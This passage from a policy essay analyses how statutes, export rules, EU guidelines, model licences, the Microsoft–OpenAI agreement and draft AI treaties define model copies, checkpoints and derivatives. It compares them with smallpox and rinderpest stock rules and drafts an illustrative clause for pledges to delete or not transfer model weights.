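California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 also has no category for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but doesn't define that phrase.

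New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in 2025, covered some models that share no weights with the original. Its definition of a frontier model included any model made by knowledge distillation from a larger one, meaning trained on the larger model's outputs, at a computing cost of more than $5 million. New York amended the act before its start date of 1 January 2027, so the final wording may differ. There doesn't seem to be a federal statute with a comparable definition.

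### The export rule that never took hold

The closest federal text is an export regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), issued by the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. It added model weights to the list of items that can need a government licence to leave the United States, under their own entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

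The entry covered the "parameters" of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, parameters meant any value learned during training, and the count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 would be over the limit. SB 1047 didn't specify whether to add the operations from training and fine-tuning together.

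"Any value learned during training" describes weights well at any precision and in any format. It applies less clearly to the rest of a saved training state. The master weights are learned values, but it is debatable whether Adam's running averages are "learned".

The limit also excluded checkpoints saved before training reached it. Suppose a full run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A checkpoint saved 80% of the way through has used only 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so this entry would not have required a licence to export it. The recipient could have finished the run with the remaining 20% of the computation. SB 1047's limit of 10^26 operations would have had the same effect.

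Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the control as applying to certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning those whose weights are kept private. Weights that anyone could download were exempt. This makes sense for an export control, because a licence can't keep a public file inside the country. However, a private variant of a public model needs separate treatment, because its owner may have added a dangerous capability that the public version lacks. The cumulative count of training computation for that variant would also include what someone else had spent training the exempt public model.

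Exporters never had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave them 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, but on 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement didn't itself remove the rule from the regulations, but ECCN 4E091 has had no practical effect since. Sanctions and controls on military uses can still block a particular transfer of weights, but they don't define what counts as a copy or a derivative. A developer that wants to promise not to transfer weights therefore has to supply its own definition.

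### When Europe treats a changed model as the same model

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models classify later training by who did it. A model's life begins with its large pretraining run and includes any further development by the same provider or on its behalf, before or after release. A provider therefore can't escape its duties by fine-tuning and renaming its model.

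Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the trillion-parameter model, that threshold would be 1.5 × 10^24 operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it must document its own training data but not the original developer's.

Outsiders often don't know how much computation a developer used to train a model. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If the trillion-parameter model were in the second group, a modifier who couldn't estimate its training computation would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10^22 operations, 1/45 of the limit for a modifier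 who could. The legal status of the same modified file could therefore depend on what its maker knew.

The rule for a provider's own later versions would suit a deletion pledge quite well, because an order to delete "the model" would then include them. The one-third rule has the same weakness as California's limits. Llemma would have exceeded it, and so would a forbidden model that a company bought from its developer and kept training. The guidelines establish that a customer who lightly modifies a copy hasn't become a provider, but they don't settle whether that copy is still the original model.

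Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider could withdraw every version from sale and still keep all the weights.

### Licences that cover a model's students

Developers who publish weights often attach conditions that they want to apply to whatever users make from the weights. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022, prohibits certain harmful uses and requires users to pass the prohibitions on. BigScience, a research collaboration, released another licence in the OpenRAIL-M family, whose members have similar wording.

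The licence defines "Model" to include checkpoints, learned weights and parameters, and it explicitly counts optimizer states among the parameters. None of the laws above mentions optimizer states. The accompanying code is in a separate category, "Complementary Material", which covers scripts for running and evaluating the model and for preparing data. The licence does not cover the training data.

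"Derivatives of the Model" include modifications of the model and works based on it, which would cover quantized copies, fine-tuned variants and probably adapters. They also include any other model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or outputs "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". The licence gives training on synthetic data from the original as an example. A model trained on the original's outputs can therefore be a derivative even if its maker never had the original's weights.

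Google's terms for its Gemma models, up to Gemma 3, used almost the same definition. They added that outputs are not derivatives, so the terms did not cover an email written by Gemma, though they did cover a model trained on a million such emails to imitate Gemma. The terms also required users to delete all copies of Gemma and all "Model Derivatives" in their possession or control if Google ended the agreement because they had broken it. Read literally, that included student models like the one trained on emails. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such clause.

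Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 regulates student models, meaning those trained on Llama's outputs, without calling them derivatives. Anyone who trains and distributes one must put "Llama" at the start of its name. When the licence ends, the user must delete the "Llama Materials", which include Meta's own models, code and documentation but not student models.

The best reason to include student models is that distillation can transfer a lot of ability with very little compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by the much larger R1. The student scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning.

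If those samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student was trained on each one twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations and cost less than $3,000 at the price assumed earlier. That would be far below the $5 million minimum in New York's 2025 text. A company that expected a deletion order could train a student first, then delete the teacher completely and keep much of the teacher's value. It could also keep the samples and train the student later.

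But the Qwen student also shows that such a definition can be unfair. Alibaba's pretraining accounted for almost all of the computation used to train the student, and none of its weights came from R1. A licence or order requiring DeepSeek to delete everything derived from R1 would force the company to destroy a model that was mostly someone else's work. The student is also much smaller than R1, and a good score in mathematics doesn't show that it inherited R1's other abilities.

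Enforcement is also difficult because neither tests of common origin nor comparisons of answers can reliably identify a model trained on another model's answers. A licence binds the people who accept it, but someone who finds Gemma's answers on a public website may never have accepted Gemma's licence. The licensor may not own those answers either, because US copyright law requires a human author.

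Models now also train on web pages that contain text from many other models. The words "in order to cause" help by excluding developers that picked up such text by accident. But they make the definition depend on intention, so a developer that deliberately trained on a rival's answers could claim that it only wanted good training data.

As with customers' variants, these objections carry less weight when a pledge concerns a dangerous capability. But a definition based on outputs alone would still cover a student model that learned only to write emails, even though this training would make it no more dangerous.

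### What Microsoft may keep from OpenAI

Contracts between companies can separate the parts of a model more finely. Under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence.

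The announcement then lists what research does not include: model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and anything related to data centre hardware and software. Microsoft retained its rights to all of these. Weights are of little use to a recipient that lacks either the architecture or the software to run them. This suggests that, under a non-transfer pledge, withholding the architecture and inference code could add some protection if the weights leaked, at least when the design isn't already public.

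The list doesn't mention checkpoints, optimizer states, training code or training data. Training code might belong with the confidential methods, but an intermediate checkpoint could count as either "model weights" or a product of research. Under the announcement, research also includes models intended only for internal use. The same kind of file could therefore fall under either set of rights, depending on what OpenAI planned to do with it.

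The companies amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The public summary of the amendment neither repeats nor withdraws the list, and the full contract isn't public, so outsiders can't be sure whether the list still applies.

### Draft treaties that regulate training

Two related draft treaties show what states might agree to if they wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised version in which the United States and China would lead the agreement. Both drafts are meant as examples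 for negotiators to change.

The drafts define chips in great detail but barely define models. Article II of the website's version explains parameters only in a parenthesis within its definition of a training run, as things like "weights and biases". Neither version defines a copy, a checkpoint or a derivative. Both versions separate pretraining from post-training, and count any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

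Both would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. The trillion-parameter model took 4.5 × 10^24, so nobody could train it once the treaty was in force, but if it already existed, its owner could keep and use it. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the limit as of mid-2025, and note that many have public weights that no treaty could stop people from using. They want to prevent large modifications of those models instead.

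How well this would prevent a holder from recovering a deleted model depends on what they still had. Finishing the example run from a snapshot at 90% of the tokens would take 4.5 × 10^23 operations, more than the post-training limit allows. Averaging 32 saved checkpoints would take only 3 × 10^13 operations and might not count as training, because the definition requires a process that optimises the parameters. Both drafts would also permit many small post-training runs on one model. ECCN 4E091 counted successive runs together, but neither draft includes such a rule. In the version by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to approve each run above 10^22 operations and could notice a series of them.

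Neither draft requires a state to delete weights, even after a violation, though the listed penalties include sanctions and giving up AI hardware. A state that discovers a training run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume if the treaty's technical body approves. Resuming requires a saved checkpoint, so the drafts seem to assume that someone keeps one. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, but there is no similar rule for a damaged or partial copy of a model.

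Scher and colleagues explain that their agreement is meant to take effect before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. They acknowledge that if one already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The omission is reasonable if no such model exists yet, but it becomes more serious the longer states wait, because the agreement would leave any dangerous model trained in the meantime with its owner.

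The drafts would also create new copies, because a state has to give the technical body checkpoints from monitored runs on request, including the final model. The website's version prohibits that body from sharing information about a declared run unless it finds a violation, but the later version requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Another article in the same draft bars states from gaining access to models they didn't train, unless the owner agrees. It isn't clear which rule would apply to a checkpoint, and no provision specifies when the technical body must delete it.

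A state that leaves the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The draft gives chip-making equipment as an example of such an asset but doesn't mention weights. The state must also help certify that it can no longer deploy dangerous systems. This arguably requires it to give up those systems' weights, but a government that wanted to keep them could point to that omission.

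### The texts compared

In the table, "covered" means that an artifact falls within a text's main definition, regardless of what the text requires. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings. "Optimizer averages" means the optimizer's running statistics, excluding the master weights.

| Text | Exact copies | Quantized copies | Mid-training checkpoints | Optimizer averages | Fine-tuned variants | Adapters alone | Models trained on outputs |
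|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Probably covered | Covered above 10^26 operations | Excluded | Covered, but unclear at $10 million or less | Probably excluded | Excluded, unless large enough themselves |
| ECCN 4E091 (not enforced) | Covered, unless public | Probably covered | Covered above 10^26 operations | Unclear | Covered if total training reaches 10^26 | Unclear | Excluded, unless large enough themselves |
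| EU guidelines | Unclear | Unclear | Covered for the same provider | Unclear | Covered for the same provider; a new model for others above one third | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenRAIL-M | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if meant to perform similarly |
| Gemma terms, up to Gemma 3 | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if meant to perform similarly |
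| Microsoft and OpenAI list | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Both draft treaties | Excluded if they already exist | Excluded | Covered only by a duty to hand them over | Unclear | Excluded; only the training has a limit | Excluded; only the training has a limit | Excluded; only the training has a limit |

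## How could a clause be written so that keeping one artifact does not defeat it?

Smallpox had disappeared by 1980 and rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, by 2011, but laboratories still held samples of both viruses. A laboratory could grow more virus from a single vial, so the agreements on these stocks had to define what counted as the virus. A deletion pledge similarly has to define whether checkpoints, patches and compressed copies count as the weights.

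### Limits on smallpox DNA

The World Health Organization (WHO) lets only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep live variola, the smallpox virus. Other researchers may need parts of its DNA, for example to develop diagnostic tests. Under WHO rules of May 2008, reprinted in its *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015), no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the genome at any one time. The genome has about 186,000 base pairs, or "letters", so the limit is about 37,000.

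Five laboratories could still each obtain a different fifth of the genome and together hold all of it. This is harder because recipients must also agree not to pass the DNA on without WHO's permission, and must report every year on what they hold.

The rules are looser for short pieces. Identified laboratories may exchange pieces of up to 500 base pairs for use in test kits, as long as these add up to no more than 20% of the genome. Laboratories may also make test chips that carry the entire genome in strands of fewer than 80 base pairs, fixed to a surface. WHO presumably exempts these chips from the 20% limit because strands that short would be of little use for rebuilding the virus.

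### What counts as rinderpest

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, then known as OIE) defined rinderpest material by what it could become. The definition in WOAH's *Resolution No. 21* (2017) covers strains of the virus, vaccines (even expired ones), samples from infected animals, diagnostic material that contains or encodes live virus, full-length copies of the genetic material, and engineered viruses with sequences unique to rinderpest. A fragment of any length is excluded only if it could not become part of a related virus that replicates.

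The list also includes samples from animals that vets suspected of having the disease, so a laboratory can't keep an untested sample on the grounds that nobody has proved what is in it.

Countries must destroy material containing rinderpest virus or send it to an approved facility, where it can remain their property. FAO and WOAH keep a single global inventory, and an annual form in WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* records what each institution holds and what it has destroyed, sent or received in the past year. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of known holders fell from 44 laboratories in 2011 to 14 institutes in 2021. Two of the six unapproved holders still had no plans to destroy their stocks or send them elsewhere.

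Several institute directors told Budke and colleagues that they weren't familiar with the details of their own stocks. One approved facility found rinderpest sequences in a sample of a different virus, which a search of the inventory for rinderpest would have missed. Staff had probably contaminated the sample in the late 1990s while working with both viruses.

### The vials found in 2014

On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist preparing to move out of a shared cold room found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labeled as variola. Judging by the labels, the collection dated from between about 1946 and 1964. WHO reported that the variola vials still contained viable virus.

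In its review of the find, FDA (2016) concluded that it had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories when smallpox was eradicated, and that no single person was responsible for everything in the room. Its staff took about five hours to contact the official in charge of dangerous agents on the campus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took 16 vials (six of variola, one of another virus and nine whose labels didn't identify their contents) and destroyed them under WHO observation in February 2015. The FDA then searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing.

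### Where the comparison with weights fails

Some laboratories sequenced their rinderpest stocks, recording the virus's full genetic code, before destroying them. Pirbright Institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019) describes how the British laboratory did this with its archive, under a project that allowed it to keep only a few reference samples. The institute's *Rinderpest destruction what happens next* gives a later count of nearly 200 samples sequenced and more than 3,000 vials destroyed.

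This approach works for a virus because a sequence in a database can't infect a cow, and turning it back into a virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill. But a file that lists a model's weights is the model, so a company that recorded the weights before deleting them would still have the model.

A percentage limit like the one for variola DNA would also suit weights poorly, because the share of the weights a file contains is a poor guide to the file's value. WOAH's test is a better fit, because a drafter can replace "could this fragment become part of a live virus?" with a limit on recovery cost.

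Developers would also have a much stronger reason to look for gaps in a definition than the laboratories holding rinderpest samples did. Most of the remaining samples were apparently just sitting in storage, while a company that deletes a model may be giving up its best product.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, and its dates and numbers are placeholders. It covers a case in which the developer of the trillion-parameter model has promised another party to delete the model because of what it can do. The clause follows WOAH in combining a list with a catch-all. It also adds a small allowance for fragments and requires the developer to report anything it finds later.

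1. From 1 March 2027, the developer must not hold any covered artifact, whenever it was made.
2. Covered artifacts include the model's weights at any precision and in any format or order, whether whole, divided or encrypted. They also include its master weights and every checkpoint from its training.
3. They include anything derived from those artifacts by copying, converting, compressing, pruning, merging or further training, such as fine-tuned variants, adapters and patches. This paragraph does not apply to the model's answers, test reports, hashes or training logs. An inspector may keep up to 0.1% of the weights to help identify other copies.
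4. They include any other item that the developer made or collected for the model, or made with its help, if the item is enough to recover the model's capability with fewer than 1.1 × 10^24 further operations. The item may be enough alone or together with other things that the developer has or could readily obtain. A model has recovered the capability if it reaches the pass marks on the tests in the annex.
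5. The developer also holds whatever a subsidiary, contractor or cloud provider stores for it. If it has given a covered artifact to anyone else, it must ask them to delete it and report any refusal or missing reply.
6. By 1 March 2027, the developer must submit an inventory that shows where each covered artifact was and when it deleted it. If it finds another one later, it must report it within three days, must not use it, and must delete it within 30 days. A file that may contain the weights counts as covered until the developer shows that it does not.
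7. The developer may leave one sealed copy with a named custodian as evidence, until a date stated in the inventory. It may keep weights that anyone could download before the parties signed. It may also keep backups that it locked before signing and cannot delete early, if it lists them, never restores the model from them, and lets them expire within 12 months.

The figure in the catch-all, paragraph 4, is a quarter of the computation used in the original training run. The words "made or collected for the model, or made with its help" exclude unrelated models. Without them, the clause would cover an equally capable model that the developer had licensed from a rival, because that model would pass the tests without further training.

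Paragraph 1 forbids holding an artifact, so it also applies to a model that an engineer later restores from an old backup.

### Applying the clause

| Artifact | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serving copy | Yes | Listed |
| Locked backup | Yes, but the developer may keep it until it expires | Listed, with an exception of up to 12 months |
| Checkpoint at 90% of the tokens | Yes | Listed; finishing it would take only 4.5 × 10^23 operations |
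| Running averages without weights | Disputed | Training produced them along with the weights, but they save almost no computation |
| 4-bit copy | Yes | Derived by compression |
| Customer's adapter | Yes on the developer's servers; disputed elsewhere | Derived by further training, but it may belong to the customer |
| Patch sequence | Yes | Derived; with an old checkpoint, it restores the final weights exactly |
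| Training data with code | No at first; disputed later | Repeating the run would take 4.5 × 10^24 operations, but this falls over time |
| Successor trained on the model's outputs | Disputed | Depends on the tests and on how the developer got the outputs |

The clause needs a list as well as a catch-all because of cases like a checkpoint from halfway through training. Completing the original run from that checkpoint would take twice as many operations as the threshold, but producing a weaker finished model would take far fewer, and that model might still worry the other party. Because the list covers the checkpoint, nobody has to estimate how dangerous the weaker model would be.

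A list of artifacts isn't enough. For example, paragraphs 2 and 3 don't cover a decryption key, but the key would restore the model at once if used on an encrypted copy that a former contractor still holds.

The running averages might count as "derived", because training computed them from gradients that depended on the weights. A developer could reply that they aren't a copy or a conversion of anything on the list. Naming them in paragraph 2 would be the simplest solution. The developer would lose very little by deleting them.

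Asking for adapters to be deleted raises a question of fairness to the customers who trained them. Suppose a hospital has downloaded an adapter that it trained. The hospital never signed the pledge, so it can refuse the developer's request to delete the adapter. Once the base model is gone, the hospital would lose little more by deleting the adapter, and doing so would prevent it from becoming useful again if the base model leaked. A merged variant would keep working without the base model, so the hospital would lose far more by deleting it, but the developer would also have a much stronger reason to ask.

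Whether the clause covers a successor trained on the model's outputs depends almost entirely on the pass marks in the annex. Suppose a student model nearly matches its teacher's score in mathematics, as DeepSeek's did. If the pass mark were the teacher's score, the student would be exempt, and a developer could aim to stay just below the mark. The student might meet a lower mark, so the parties should set pass marks at the level of ability that worries them rather than at the original model's best results.

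The developer might also dispute whether it made the successor "with the model's help". It clearly did if it used the model to generate a million answers for training the successor, but this is much less clear if it trained the successor on web pages that happened to include a few of the model's answers.

### Keeping the exceptions narrow

Temporary exceptions can last for decades. In 1996, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, set 1999 as the date for destroying the last stocks of variola, the smallpox virus, then postponed it to allow essential research. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly again endorsed keeping the stocks in 2024 and plans another review for 2029 or sooner. The research may well justify this, but a drafter who wants a sealed copy of a model to be temporary should require its deletion on a fixed date unless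 both parties agree to an extension.

The custodian would also need supervision. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists inspections of the Russian repository in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026. WOAH (2019) requires approved rinderpest facilities to give notice before they accept material from other institutes, which helps preserve the chain of custody. A model's custodian could give similar notice and record everyone who had access to the copy.

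A custodian might also help a developer that had promised to preserve its models. The developer could keep ownership of the sealed copy, as countries can with rinderpest samples. But the clause allows a sealed copy only as evidence, so the parties would have to agree on a separate exception for preservation and decide who could open the copy.

The exception for public weights depends on when the weights became public. If it applied to anything public at the time of an inspection, a developer could escape the pledge by publishing the model. The exception also applies only to the files that were public, so the pledge would still cover a checkpoint or fine-tuned variant that the developer had never released.

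The exception for backups applies only to locks that existed before the parties signed. Otherwise, the developer could lock a new backup the day before the deadline and keep it for a year. If the developer can destroy the encryption key for one backup without affecting others, it can delete that backup early and doesn't need the exception.

### Changing the clause for a non-transfer pledge

In a non-transfer pledge, the clause would allow the developer to keep covered artifacts but forbid letting another party obtain them. The recovery test would then depend on what the recipient already has. An adapter, for example, could be enough to recover the weights if the recipient has the base model, as could a patch if they have the previous version, or a key if they have an encrypted copy.

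The developer may not know what a recipient already holds. It could require each recipient to declare this in writing before a transfer, much as WHO requires an agreement between the laboratories that send and receive variola DNA. But recipients can lie, and their holdings can change. If the base model leaked a year after the developer had sent someone an adapter, the recipient would have a working variant, and the developer couldn't take the adapter back. A clause that covers adapters and patches regardless of what the recipient holds at the time would be safer.

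The clause would also need to count transfers together. Otherwise, a developer could send a fifth of the weights to the same partner each month and argue that no single transfer was enough to recover the model. WHO's 20% limit avoids this by counting everything a laboratory holds at one time.

Outputs are harder to deal with. A customer with a good base model could train a student on the model's answers with far less computation than the threshold. If the student reached the pass marks, selling an ordinary chat service could be a breach under the recovery test. The clause should therefore exempt answers to customers, but it could separately forbid the developer from supplying answers in bulk to train another model.

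The developer would also need permission to place copies with cloud providers that run the model on its behalf, as long as the providers couldn't use the weights for themselves or pass them on. The inventory would list every organisation that had received an artifact and what it had received, instead of recording deletions.

### How a cost threshold ages

The threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 operations would cover more over time, even if it stayed the same. If algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites, the developer could match the original from scratch within the threshold after about 15 months. At the high end, a factor of 60 each year, this would take about four months.

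From then on, the training data and code would be enough to recover the model below the threshold, so the developer would have to delete them. But the developer probably uses much of the same data and code to train its other models. A clause meant to remove one model could then stop most of the developer's work, although neither party intended this.

Lowering the threshold to 1% of the original computation, or 4.5 × 10^22 operations, would delay the problem, which would then arise after a little over four years at the slower rate or 13 months at the faster one. The catch-all would no longer cover the checkpoint at 90% of the tokens, but the list still would. Drafters can therefore set a lower threshold if they make the list more complete.

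The clause could instead cover any item that would save the developer at least three-quarters of the computation the developer would need at that time without it. An exact copy would stay covered as long as it worked, because it would save nearly all of that computation. After two years at the slower rate, training from scratch would take 5 × 10^23 operations. If finishing the 90% checkpoint still took 4.5 × 10^23, the checkpoint would save only a tenth, and the catch-all would rightly stop covering it.

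A practical weakness of this version is that the parties would have to agree on how much computation training currently takes. With Barnett's range, the figure after two years could be anywhere from about 10^21 to 5 × 10^23 operations. The parties could ask an independent body to publish an estimate each year and use the most recent one in any dispute. A threshold in dollars would be even less stable, because the price of computation changes too.

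WHO's rules for variola DNA, by contrast, became too weak. The 20% limit mattered most while laboratories had few other sources of the DNA. In 2015, a WHO working group concluded that advances in making DNA would allow someone to recreate the virus, so destroying the remaining stocks would no longer be irrevocable. A Canadian team later built horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000 plus labour, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*. The researchers, Noyce and Evans, wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that probably no virus is beyond the reach of such methods. WHO has since updated its recommendations, according to its *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017). A pledge about models would probably need a review every year because training costs are falling quickly.

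### Would such a clause outlaw ordinary research?

Researchers could reasonably object that a clause covering "anything derived" from a model would prevent a lot of useful work. People who study how abilities develop during training would lose the intermediate checkpoints they need, and safety researchers who want to find out why a model became dangerous would be unable to do so. A developer that normally starts each new model from the weights of the last one would have to go back to an older model or start from scratch.

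The clause doesn't cover most other research, including published papers, test reports and general methods. It also excludes models that the developer trained independently, and it excludes training data and code as long as the threshold stays up to date.

Research on rinderpest continued under a similarly broad definition. Budke and colleagues searched the literature since 2011 and read 17 studies in full, nine of which came from approved facilities. The search turned up no holders that WOAH didn't already know about. These numbers don't measure how many projects scientists abandoned because of the rules. Some members of WHO's 2015 advisory group complained that it was unclear which smallpox research needed the live virus.

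WHO's rules let scientists apply for approval to make a piece of variola DNA longer than 500 base pairs. A pledge could likewise let researchers apply to study a particular checkpoint on the custodian's premises, for a stated purpose and without taking a copy away. The parties would have to add this to the clause, because researchers couldn't otherwise use a copy sealed as evidence.

### Does scope matter if nobody can prove deletion?

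This drafting matters even if no one can check what was deleted, because many developers that sign a pledge or receive an order will intend to comply and will need to know which files to delete. It will not stop a developer that is determined to cheat and needs only a few loyal people to hide 2 TB on a drive that no inspector will ever find.

Scope also determines who is liable if a file turns up. If a company kept the 90% checkpoint, an executive who swore that everything covered was gone might be telling the truth under a narrow order, but not under the illustrative clause. But someone has to be able to impose a penalty. WHO's advisory group thought it unlikely that any country had written the variola DNA recommendations into law, so there was no effective penalty for breaking them.

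*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Both need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. Employees can recognise a violation more easily if the pledge is clear about what it covers. For example, an engineer might be suspicious if her manager asks her to move a checkpoint to another folder before the deletion. If the pledge lists checkpoints, she knows that keeping it is a breach, but if it mentions only "the model", she might decide that there is nothing to report.

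The clause's wording determines what inspectors have to measure. Baker and colleagues argue that states should be able to verify a rule on large-scale AI if it specifies measurable properties of models, data and code, although much of the necessary technology still needs development. The catch-all mostly meets this condition because it uses test scores and a count of operations. "Derived from" is harder to measure because it depends on a file's history. Baker and colleagues also point out that a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to achieve its purpose, which could happen here if the tests in the annex measure the wrong abilities.

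Their methods focus on computation that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and would not necessarily detect a file in storage or a model running on a few chips. The original training run would take 2,000 chips about 65 days, so it might just be large enough to notice. Finishing the run from the 90% checkpoint would take the same chips only six and a half days. If the pledge lets a developer keep that checkpoint, it could rebuild the model in a run that inspectors might well miss, whereas a developer that had deleted every checkpoint would need a long run that they have some chance of detecting.

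The inventory makes inspection simpler, because inspectors who find an unlisted covered file don't need to prove that anyone meant to hide it. But if every late discovery led to a heavy penalty, an engineer who found a forgotten backup would have a reason to keep quiet. The pledge should therefore reserve the heaviest penalties for developers that conceal or use a file, and allow much more leniency for those that search properly and promptly report what they find.
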